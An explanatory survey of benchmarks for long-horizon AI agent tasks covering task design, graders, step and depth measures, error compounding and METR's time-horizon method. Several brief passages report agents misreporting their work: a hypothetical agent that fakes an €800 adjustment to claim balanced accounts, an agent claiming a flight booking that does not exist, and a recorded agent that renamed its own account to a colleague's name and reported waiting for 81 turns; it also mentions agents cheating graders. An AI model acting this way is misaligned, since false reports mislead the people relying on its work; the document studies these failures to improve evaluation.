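# Benchmarks for long-horizon AI agent tasks and what they cover

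## Long-horizon tasks and the parts of an agent benchmark

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, such as commands or calls to other software, and reading their results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare agents. Long-horizon benchmarks use tasks whose outcome depends on keeping track of state, respecting dependencies or recovering from errors over many interactions. Typical examples are rebuilding a software library, repairing a scientific analysis and closing a company's monthly accounts. Single questions do not reveal how agents fail at such work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes agents that forget an earlier decision or declare a half-finished job done, although the same models solve hard reasoning problems in one go.

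Chen and colleagues distinguish three properties that researchers often conflate: horizon, context length and memory. Horizon is the number of decisions or actions a task requires. Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Memory is whether the whole system retains information from one step or session to another. An agent with a short context can still finish a long task if something summarizes its progress along the way, and even a very long context doesn't guarantee that information carries over between sessions.

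### An agent at work

Suppose a company gives an agent access to a mailbox, a purchasing database and a spreadsheet, and asks it to reconcile one supplier's September invoices. The agent must check each invoice against the order and the record of goods received, approve those that match and list the rest. A standing rule forbids it from approving any invoice above €5,000 without a manager's consent.

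The language model only reads and writes text. A separate program, the harness, carries out the actions the model writes, passes the results back and manages the model's context, deciding how much of the past the model sees at its next step. A turn is one exchange in which the model issues one or more actions and then reads the results.

In its first turn, the agent searches the mailbox and finds nine messages with invoices attached. In its second, it notes the figures, including invoice 1047, which bills 120 units at €40 each, or €4,800. The agent never opens a tenth message, with an unhelpful subject line, that corrects the quantity to 100. A few turns later, the database shows that 100 units arrived. The agent infers that 20 went missing, withholds approval, writes to the warehouse about a short delivery and enters the shortage in the spreadsheet. These steps are sensible if 120 units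 were billed. The agent discovers a problem only at the end, about twenty turns after missing the correction, when its total differs from the supplier's monthly statement by €800. A good agent traces the difference back to the mailbox, withdraws the warehouse query, approves the invoice and corrects the row. A worse one adds an €800 adjustment line and reports that the accounts balance.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, describe the same loop of observing, planning, acting and updating memory, and note that a failure can begin at any stage and compound in later cycles. In one of their cases, a command fails because the agent lacks permission, but the agent overlooks the error and keeps issuing commands that depend on the change the failed command was meant to make.

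The invoice task is long because the agent has to read one result before it can choose the next action, and because it acts on what it believes about earlier results. Increasing the number of invoices from nine to nine hundred would not, on its own, make the task longer in this sense. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* that one script can complete a whole batch of independent operations in a single turn.

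### Instruction, environment, harness and budget

To turn this job into a benchmark task, a designer has to specify an instruction, an environment, a harness, a budget, a grader and a score.

The instruction is usually far more exact than anything a manager would write, because a program will look for the answer. *Skill2Env* (2026), a method for generating tasks, includes one close to the example above. The agent checks a consultancy's billed lines against contract terms, its travel claims against scanned receipts and its invoices against a payments ledger. It must deliver exactly three files, with column headings and field names specified in advance. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a flaw found in an audit of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the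 tests assume a particular location, an agent can fail through no fault of its own.

The environment contains the files, programs and data the agent can access. Designers usually put it in a container, an isolated copy of a computer system that starts in the same state for every run.

Harnesses vary in complexity. Huang and colleagues use one that limits reply length, truncates long outputs, stops waiting for slow commands, and summarizes the record of a run when it outgrows the model's context. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a more elaborate harness that splits the job into subtasks and runs each in a fresh context with its own budget. After each subtask, it inspects the environment with read-only tools. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a comparison isolates the difference between models only if the harness stays the same.

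The budget caps turns, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), money or time. A sample instruction in *AutoDataBench* (2026) allows about 50 turns, while *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows three hours. The choice can affect results, because under a time limit a slow agent that was on its way to the answer fails just as an incapable one does.

### Graders and scores

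A verifier is a program that checks whether the final state or output meets the task's requirements. For the invoice task, it could query the database for the status of invoice 1047 and ignore what the agent wrote about it. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no booking. Verifiers are usually strict. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, each check *c* returns 1 or 0 on the final state *e*, and the task passes only if the product of all the checks, V(*e*) = ∏ *c*(*e*), equals 1, so a single failed check fails the task.

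However, an agent can reach the right final state in the wrong way. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores separately whether the agent reached the goal, whether it kept to the rules on the way, and whether the evidence supports its report. Its tasks include matching invoices to purchase orders before posting them.

Much office work ends in an explanation, which a program cannot easily check, so designers score it with a rubric, a written list of criteria that people or a model apply. In one task from *OfficeTown* (2026), a manager asks for workpapers on customer deposits, card clearing and vendor credits. The agent starts with 35 files and has to explain the differences it cannot resolve and name the evidence that someone would need before making an adjustment. The grader uses 13 weighted criteria that the agent never sees.

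An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's work or labels its failures. It may grade against a rubric, which is a separate document that other graders can also use. Judges can handle free wording, such as accepting "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes" as the same answer. Anthropic notes that they cost more than code-based graders, vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders. Wang and colleagues calibrated their judge, which labels why runs failed. It agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.84 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect), but on a pilot set of only 40 runs, out of more than 3,100 in the study.

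Some benchmarks combine grading methods. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to build working copies of products such as a spreadsheet program. Ordinary tests check the functions, then a model operates the finished product as a user would. The score is the lower of the two results, so an attractive interface cannot make up for a broken program.

The most common summary figure is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. Huang and colleagues average it first within each task and then across tasks, so that a task with more runs does not count more. Pass@1 can hide unreliability. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. A company that uses the agent to pay invoices cares about the second figure.

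Partial-credit grading gives credit for progress through subtasks, while all-or-nothing grading gives zero for anything short of completion. Huang and colleagues deliver some tasks in segments and score a run by the share of segments it passes in a row, so a run that passes four of six segments and fails the fifth scores 0.67. Li and colleagues use a continuous scale from 0 to 1 and treat 0.95 as a near-complete solution. Partial credit is especially useful on hard tasks because it separates agents that all fail to finish. But the scores depend on what the designer counts as progress. The agent that missed the tenth message handled eight of nine invoices correctly and would get most of the credit, even though the warehouse searched for 20 units that never existed.

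### Aspects of sustained competence

Another drawback of a single score is that developers see it move by a few points and have no idea why, as the Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) report from practice in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. Sustained competence has several aspects, and an agent can be strong in one and weak in another.

| Aspect | What the agent does | In the invoice task |
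|---|---|---|
| Keeping state | Holds on to facts, decisions and unfinished work | Knows which invoices it has already approved |
| Following dependencies | Takes steps in the order their results require | Reads the goods-received record before approving |
| Exploring what is hidden | Looks for facts the instruction leaves out | Opens the tenth message |
| Recovering from errors | Finds the cause and undoes the consequences | Withdraws the warehouse query as well as correcting the row |
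| Obeying standing rules | Applies an early rule late in the run | Asks the manager about a €6,200 invoice in the last batch |
| Waiting for events | Pauses, then resumes when something happens | Picks up the case when the warehouse replies next day |
| Checking its own work | Tests the result before declaring it done | Compares its total with the supplier's statement |
| Judgment without quick feedback | Chooses well where no test or error message will soon correct it | Decides whether repeated small overcharges justify a change of supplier |

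The aspects interact. Chen and colleagues report research in which compressing an agent's context silently erased safety rules given at the start of a run, because nothing had used them since. A failure to keep state thus led to a failure to obey rules. Zhu and colleagues test checking and recovery together by having an operation return an unclear status. The operation took effect in one version of the task but not in the other, and the agent has to find out which, because retrying without checking could mean paying a supplier twice.

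Designers can deliberately create most of these situations. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, describe tests that inject failed calls or change a web page while the agent is using it. Judgment without quick feedback is harder to test this way, because a benchmark's grader needs a known answer. Anthropic similarly notes that experts may disagree on whether the synthesis in a research report is comprehensive.

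### Where the tasks come from

Real artifacts are the first of four sources of tasks. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept changes that the project had adopted, that resolved a reported issue and edited the test files, and that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks, each with a real problem and a ready-made verifier, and took little human work per task. The designers gave up control over the problems and tests by using them as they found them.

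OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from a set of 500 that experts had already screened. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that required one particular implementation or checked for functions the description never mentioned. The auditors chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the rate does not apply to the whole set, but the flawed problems they found still make up about one-sixth of the 500. Public material also leaks into training data. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks.

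Expert-written tasks avoid much of this, because the experts can keep them private and write tests that fit the instructions. But they take a lot of work to make. According to Li and colleagues, each one needs a plausible project, a reproducible solution, robust hidden tests and a grader for partial progress. For *SWE-Marathon*, 11 contributors produced 20 accepted tasks. Desai and colleagues tried the candidate tasks on leading agents, read the logs to distinguish weak agents from broken tasks, and had another agent look for ways to pass without doing the work.

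In a simulated organization, the designers invent a company with its own records, policies and software. They know its entire state, can reset it after each run and can let an agent issue refunds without harming anybody. They can also time events. Zhu and colleagues, for example, deliver a correction when an agent first uses the outdated figure. Building the first simulated company takes a lot of work, but many tasks can then share it. It is less realistic than a real company because it contains only the messy details that somebody thought to include. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that success with their purpose-built booking and file tools does not show that an agent could manage an ordinary desktop.

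Generated tasks, which a language model writes with little human help, offer the most control and cost the least. *WorkRover* (2026) sets targets in advance for the number of turns, the share of distracting material and the dependencies between applications. *Tev* (2026) describes a generator that creates a set of records and gives the agent a corrupted copy, so that the original serves as the answer key. However, a task that a generator meant to be long may not be. Huang and colleagues object that most generators confirm only that a task is solvable, and never measure whether an agent could write its later commands without seeing what the earlier ones returned. The sources of tasks also overlap. *WorkBorne* (2026), for instance, automatically derives tasks and rubrics from the files that real work starts from and ends with.

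### From minutes to hours

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) described its 812 tasks on working copies of shopping, forum and office websites as long-horizon, though the students who tried a sample took 110 seconds per task on average. The reference fixes in *SWE-bench*, from the same year, change about 33 lines of code on average. Benchmarks with tasks of this size shaped the field through 2024. By June 2026, Desai and colleagues were giving agents two to ten hours per task, for projects they estimate would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. In October, Li and colleagues doubled their own time limit from 90 minutes to three hours. Clock time depends heavily on how fast a model runs, which is one reason researchers also measure length by the steps a task requires or the time a human expert needs.

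## Measuring length by steps

A step count can describe either a task or an agent's attempt at it. The required horizon is the number of steps the task needs when done well. The realized horizon is the number of steps, tokens or hours a particular agent spends. Repeating a failed step increases the realized horizon but not the required one. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an agent that takes 50 actions on a simple job because one part keeps going wrong, and they class this as repeated failure on a short task.

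### What inflates an agent's step count

One recorded run shows how much the two horizons can differ. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run contains 98 actions over 22 minutes, but the only changes outside the agent were the new account name and the misdirected message.

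Software work shows the same inflation on a larger scale. In one run of *SWE-Marathon*, Desai and colleagues counted 877 identical tool calls in a row. In Terminus 2, an open-source harness, 32% of all calls repeated an earlier call with the same arguments, compared with 4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Token use also depended on the harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Most of these tokens are repetition too, because a harness resends the accumulated history to the model at every call. Text the models wrote made up only about 0.5% of the total. Runs that used more tokens did not pass more often. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by token use, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%.

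The number of steps a person needs is a rough measure of the length of an on-screen task. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark of agents that operate business software, people needed an average of 5.6 steps for simple tasks and 41.4 for complex ones. The agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps on the simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on the complex ones. Newer models succeed far more often, but they still often take more steps than people. *ComponentBench* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, using the Browser-Use harness, solved 95.2% of tasks but only 56.1% within the human number of steps. This comparison favors the agent because one Browser-Use step can include up to four clicks or keystrokes. People also take unnecessary steps, so a human count may exceed the number a task requires.

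If a benchmark reports task length as the average number of turns its agents take, its tasks therefore seem longer when the agents are worse. A designer who selects tasks by turn count may also end up choosing those the reference agent struggled with.

### Intrinsic horizon and compositional depth

Wang, Bai and colleagues describe a task independently of any agent by its intrinsic horizon, H*, the minimum number of effective actions an optimal policy needs to complete it. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping website has H* = 8, from the first search through filtering by price and sorting by rating to the checkout. Designers can establish H* from expert demonstrations, a program that solves the task or a formal specification.

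H* is clear only if the unit of action is clear. On a website, one click is a natural unit, but in a terminal, the agent can type one command containing a loop that edits a thousand files, so the same job could count as one action or a thousand. The definition also doesn't specify how much the optimal policy knows at the start. A policy that already knows the address of the right product page can skip the search.

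Wang, Bai and colleagues' second measure, compositional depth *s*, is meant to capture planning. It is the largest number of decision points on any path through the task. A task of the form "if A holds, carry out plan B, otherwise plan C, then merge the results" has *s* = 3, and a plain sequence has *s* = 1. Their experiments that vary task length use *s* more loosely, as the number of subtasks, so three unrelated errands in a row also have *s* = 3. It therefore does not measure how strongly later steps depend on earlier ones.

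### Work and depth

Huang and colleagues separate the amount of labor in a terminal task from the dependence between its steps, using two quantities borrowed from parallel computing. The work, W*, counts the operations the task would take if the agent already knew the state of the environment. The depth, D*, counts the turns the agent must take in sequence because it has to read the result of each before choosing the next.

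W* is the number of lines in the shortest list of commands with which someone could pass the task if they knew every file, version and setting on the machine and had no limit on reply length or waiting time. It doesn't include exploration or error recovery, because this person would have nothing to investigate.

D* brings back the uncertainty. A strategy π chooses each batch of commands from the instruction and the outputs so far, and may draw on general knowledge. Let *E* be the set of starting states that differ only in details the instruction leaves open, such as file contents, software versions and default settings. The agent cannot tell these states apart before it acts. Let *n*(π, *e*) be the number of turns that strategy π needs from state *e*, or infinity if it never succeeds. Then:

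D* = min over π of ( max over *e* in *E* of *n*(π, *e*) )

The inner part finds the worst starting state for a given strategy, and the outer part picks the strategy with the shortest worst case. D* is the smallest number of turns that is enough for every possible hidden state. Using the worst case keeps a lucky guess from lowering D*. For example, a strategy that always tries the same port number finishes in one turn on the machine that uses that port, but fails on all the others.

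In each of two hypothetical tasks, an agent must correct six wrong settings in a server program that reloads whenever a setting changes. In the first task, a colleague's note on the machine lists all six corrections. The agent reads the note in its first turn and types six commands in its second. The second task has no note. The program stops at the first wrong setting it reaches and logs an error, so the agent can't see the next error until it fixes the current one. The agent reads the first error in turn one, fixes that setting and reads the second error in turn two, and continues this way until it fixes the sixth setting in turn seven. Someone who already knew the correct values would type the same six commands in both tasks.

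| | Work W* | Depth D* |
|---|---|---|
| Six corrections listed in a note | 6 | 2 |
| Six corrections revealed one at a time | 6 | 7 |

The second task is deep only if each complaint takes some interpretation. If every complaint followed the same pattern, such as "port must be 8080", the agent could look at one, write a loop that reads each message and applies the fix, and finish in two turns. A dependency adds to D* only when the model could not have written the later commands before seeing the earlier output, even with branches for different outcomes. Huang and colleagues give an unfamiliar error message and code that needs patching as typical cases.

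### How errors compound

Each required step is a chance to fail. Suppose a task needs *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p* regardless of what happened before, and a single error ruins the task. The agent then gets the first step right with probability *p*, the first two with probability *p* × *p*, and all *n* with probability *p*ⁿ. To find the length at which the success rate has fallen to *q*, set *p*ⁿ = *q* and take logarithms of both sides. This gives *n* ln *p* = ln *q*, so:

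*n* = ln *q* / ln *p*

With *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.5, the length is 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps. With *p* = 0.999, it is about 693. These two agents would differ by only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but the second can handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, conclude from this formula that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Requiring a 90% success rate reduces the lengths to about 10 steps for the 99% agent and 105 for the 99.9% agent.

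Sinha and colleagues present the formula as an illustration, because it assumes that accuracy is constant, that steps are independent and that agents never correct themselves. All three assumptions fail in practice, and they do not all bias the result in the same direction.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested whether accuracy on a step stays the same when the task around it grows. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and had to compute a chain of values, each from the one before. The 48-step version of every problem began with the same 24 steps as the 24-step version. The model got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. If accuracy per step did not depend on task length, the two counts should differ only by chance. Zhao found an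 effect in the same direction in three further experiments with new problems, one of them on a model from another developer. For Qwen3-8B, Zhao attributes most of the effect to the longer lists in the prompt, and little to the request for more answers. Accuracy measured on short tasks would therefore have overstated how well this model does on long ones.

Earlier errors also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total, adding one number from a supplied dictionary in each turn. They then changed the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This held even for models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the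 effect, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. But reasoning does not always keep accuracy constant, since Zhao's models also reasoned and their accuracy still changed.

The evidence for such chains is less direct in realistic work. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analyzed about 7,000 runs by 22 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in applications such as calendars, online shops and databases. Lee called a tool "canonical" for a task if more than half of the successful runs used it. After a call to a non-canonical tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be non-canonical. Some of this may be harmless, because an agent that uses an unusual but workable method will also make several unusual calls in a row. Still, when the same model succeeded in some runs of a task and failed in others, the successful runs stayed closer to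 the canonical tools, and the difference appeared only in the second half of the run. *World Model Science* (2026) also reports errors that cluster in time, in cascades of limited size.

Clustering can make the formula too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on how *p* is measured. If a researcher measures *p* on the first few steps, before any error has had consequences, the formula overstates success on long tasks. If *p* is the average over whole runs, the formula can understate success. For example, if runs of 100 steps average one error each, *p* = 0.99. With independent errors, 37% of runs are flawless. If the same errors come in bursts of ten, only about one run in ten contains a burst, so roughly 90% are flawless.

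Agents that can recover from errors succeed more often than the formula predicts. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. If agents never repair anything, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step, about 60% survive. The simple formula, which treats every error as fatal, gives 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5%. The parameters are invented, but the example shows how much success depends on noticing and undoing mistakes. Real agents do recover, but not always. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, an early coding agent running on GPT-4, whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after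 a failed edit.

A related dispute concerns whether the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a version of the formula that uses human working time instead of steps. If the risk per minute is constant, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. Ord withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the fitted failure rate declined with task length for every model. If so, the constant-risk formula would underestimate success on very long tasks and overestimate it on very short ones.

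Zhao accepts that the curve flattens but disputes the explanation. Suppose half of all tasks have a reliability of 0.999 per step and the other half 0.9. Average success is then 67% on 10-step tasks and 55% on 20-step tasks, above the 45% (67% squared) expected if all tasks had the same reliability. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to fall with length because the longer tasks that agents still complete are the easy kind. Zhao proves that researchers cannot rule out a risk that rises during a task by using the curves they usually fit, however precise the measurements. To find out, they need to record whether a run is still correct at fixed points.

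### An audit of 734 terminal tasks

The *n* in the formula stands for required steps, but builders of terminal tasks usually report how many turns an agent took. To measure how much the two differ, Huang and colleagues sampled 734 tasks from six datasets. Language models generated the tasks in four of them (TMax, FACET, SETA and RST). People wrote the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and reviewed those in TerminalWorld-Verified, which come from recordings of real terminal sessions.

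The agent was told that it had at most *T* turns, advised to batch its commands, and stopped after turn *T*. The caps were 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns. The smallest cap under which the agent passed a task is *D*, an estimate of D*. The estimate of W* is the number of lines in the reference solution, excluding blank lines and comments.

The measurements came from two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. DeepSeek first ran each task twice without a step cap, and a task it failed both times received no value. It then ran the other tasks under step caps, starting with the lowest, with at most two runs at each cap. GLM then ran each task only at caps below DeepSeek's result, so it could lower the estimate but not raise it.

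A measuring model must be good at merging commands, or the result will reflect the amount of work instead of its depth. Huang and colleagues checked this with artificial tasks. Some had ten independent steps, and others had ten steps that each needed the previous answer. A script could still do the whole chain because every step was visible from the start. With three turns allowed, both measuring models passed all 12 runs, while the earlier DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed none because it worked through the steps one or two turns at a time. In a third kind of task, each answer was the key that decrypted the next step, and no model could do six such steps in three turns.

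DeepSeek solved 296 of the generated tasks, 278 of them (94%) within three turns. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten of the solved tasks took a single turn, so the model issued every command without reading any output.

| Dataset | Sampled | Solved | Median turns without a cap | Median *D* | Solved tasks with *D* of 3 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| FACET | 210 | 53 | 7 | 2 | 92% |
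| SETA | 100 | 91 | 5 | 1 | 98% |
| RST | 200 | 58 | 7 | 2 | 79% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 | 37 | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 85 | 68 | 9 | 1 | 90% |

TMax and FACET report averages of 16.3 and 11.86 turns, many times the median depths of 1 and 2. Part of that difference comes from the use of other models and harnesses, but the audit's own runs show the same pattern. Of the 170 tasks that took DeepSeek 6 to 10 turns without a cap, 96 could be passed in one turn. When limited to one turn, the model typed about as many lines of commands but produced twice as many tokens, because it had to work out in advance what it would otherwise have looked up. Such tasks can still be demanding, but they test foresight more than the ability to sustain an interaction.

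Human authorship made little difference to depth. About 10% of the solved tasks in the two human-curated datasets had a depth of five or more, compared with 6% of the generated ones. The generated tasks had a median of 68 lines of work, compared with 17 for the human-curated tasks. In the few deep human-curated tasks, agents spent their turns waiting for slow commands, reading long outputs and recovering from mistakes caused by an old program version or a damaged file. Tasks can be deeper, since the 105 that Huang and colleagues generated themselves have a median *D* of 40.

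### Depth and difficulty

To test whether deeper tasks are harder, Huang and colleagues compared *D* with other models' published pass rates on the 105 solved human-curated tasks. They used partial rank correlation, which measures how similarly two quantities order the tasks after removing the influence of a third. With work held constant, deeper tasks had lower pass rates, with a correlation of −0.31 overall and −0.49 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone. With depth held constant, the number of turns DeepSeek took without a cap had almost no correlation with pass rates (+0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to +0.26).

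Human ratings of difficulty also track depth. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks were rated easy, medium or hard by the people who wrote them. On the 37 solved tasks, these ratings correlate with depth at +0.55 once work is held constant, but neither work nor turn count correlates significantly with them once depth is held constant. The difficulty labels that generators attach to their own tasks barely predict pass rates, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.11.

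These correlations cover a narrow range of depths. Nine in ten of the human-curated tasks have a depth of three or less, so the comparison is mostly between tasks that need one turn and tasks that need two or three. When Huang and colleagues split the tasks into four groups by depth and work, only the tasks high in both were clearly harder than the rest, and deep tasks with little work were no harder than shallow ones.

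The low pass rates alone could also have produced the correlation. A model that rarely passes a task may fail it twice even under a sufficient cap, which raises *D* for the hardest tasks. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on tasks that DeepSeek had passed in both uncapped runs, where such repeated failures are rare. The correlation on the human-curated tasks strengthened to −0.43.

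### Limits of the estimate

*D* can be higher or lower than D*. Failed runs and clumsy batching raise it. Lucky guesses lower it, because the audit runs each task from its one actual starting state and takes the best of up to four attempts at each cap, while D* requires a strategy that works in every state the agent might face. For example, a model that happens to assume the right default setting gets a lower *D* than the definition allows. The caps are also coarse, so *D* = 40 means only that a run passed the task within 40 turns and none did within 20.

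The choice of models matters most for the deepest tasks. Adding GLM-5.3-Flash lowered the estimate for 40 of the 160 existing tasks it tried, usually by one cap. Of the 40 existing tasks estimated at five or more turns with DeepSeek alone, 11 dropped below five. A future model with more knowledge of unusual software, or one that writes single scripts to handle more possible outcomes, could lower the estimates again.

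The harness also affects step counts. The audit's harness shows at most 10,000 bytes of output per turn and waits at most 60 seconds for a command, so a slow installation or a long log takes extra turns. These settings were the same for every dataset, so the comparison between datasets is fair, but the absolute numbers depend on this harness.

The most serious gap is that unsolved tasks have no *D*. DeepSeek solved fewer than half of the 610 generated tasks, and only about a quarter of those from FACET. The 94% figure therefore covers only solved tasks, and the deepest tasks may well be among the unsolved ones. The sampling adds to the problem, because Huang and colleagues avoided tasks that no model had passed wherever earlier results were available. Their uncapped runs on all sampled tasks, solved or not, averaged only 6 to 13 turns per dataset. But these averages measure realized horizons,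 which can be short even for a deep task if the agent gives up early.

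## Measuring length by the time human experts need

Step counts depend on what counts as one action, whereas human working time is a common unit for different kinds of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses it to calculate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that METR estimates the model would complete with a 50% success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

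The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent works. When a model completes a two-hour task, it is usually several times faster than a person. One reason, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is that agents take fewer actions than people on these software tasks. They look things up less and often write a program in one go.

### From human times to a horizon

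METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on its tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of two and eight hours give four hours, not five. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a typical task has about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

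METR then runs the model six times on each task, within limits on tokens and time, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. The next step is to fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of human time, the curve has the S shape that statisticians call logistic. The fitting procedure picks the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Some tasks are variants of one another, so each task in a family of *n* gets a weight of 1/√*n*. Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

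*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

METR's March 2026 results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correspond roughly to *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.6. With these values, the curve gives the model a 70% chance of completing a 3-hour task, 50% for a 12-hour task and 30% for a 48-hour task. For an 80% success rate, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/4, and (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.099. The 80% time horizon is therefore 12 × 0.099 hours, or about 71 minutes, which is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

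A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length tends to pass some of them consistently and fail others consistently. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. It always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, all its runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Repeating a run therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon depends mostly on the number of different tasks.

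METR doesn't count a batch of independent jobs as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It relies on its designers' judgment to find tasks whose steps depend on one another, and doesn't measure the depth of those tasks in Huang and colleagues' sense.

### Time Horizon 1.1

METR's tasks come from three collections. Most are from HCAST, which has software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that take people from minutes to more than a day of work. RE-Bench has AI research problems, such as using small experiments to work out how performance changes as models grow. The third collection is a set of short software tasks, some of which take a person only seconds, used to measure early models that could do almost nothing else.

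The horizon of the best models on the original suite of 170 tasks doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks: 157 from HCAST, 5 from RE-Bench and 66 short ones. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a scoring program had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only 5 of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

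The new mix of tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, so the measured rate of progress increased. The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024.

| Model | Horizon on the original suite | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
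| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It also changed the software that runs the agents. Two of the five models it compared on the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software, but this explains only a small part of the shift.

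### Saturation

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including long ones that the model fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of these long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally.

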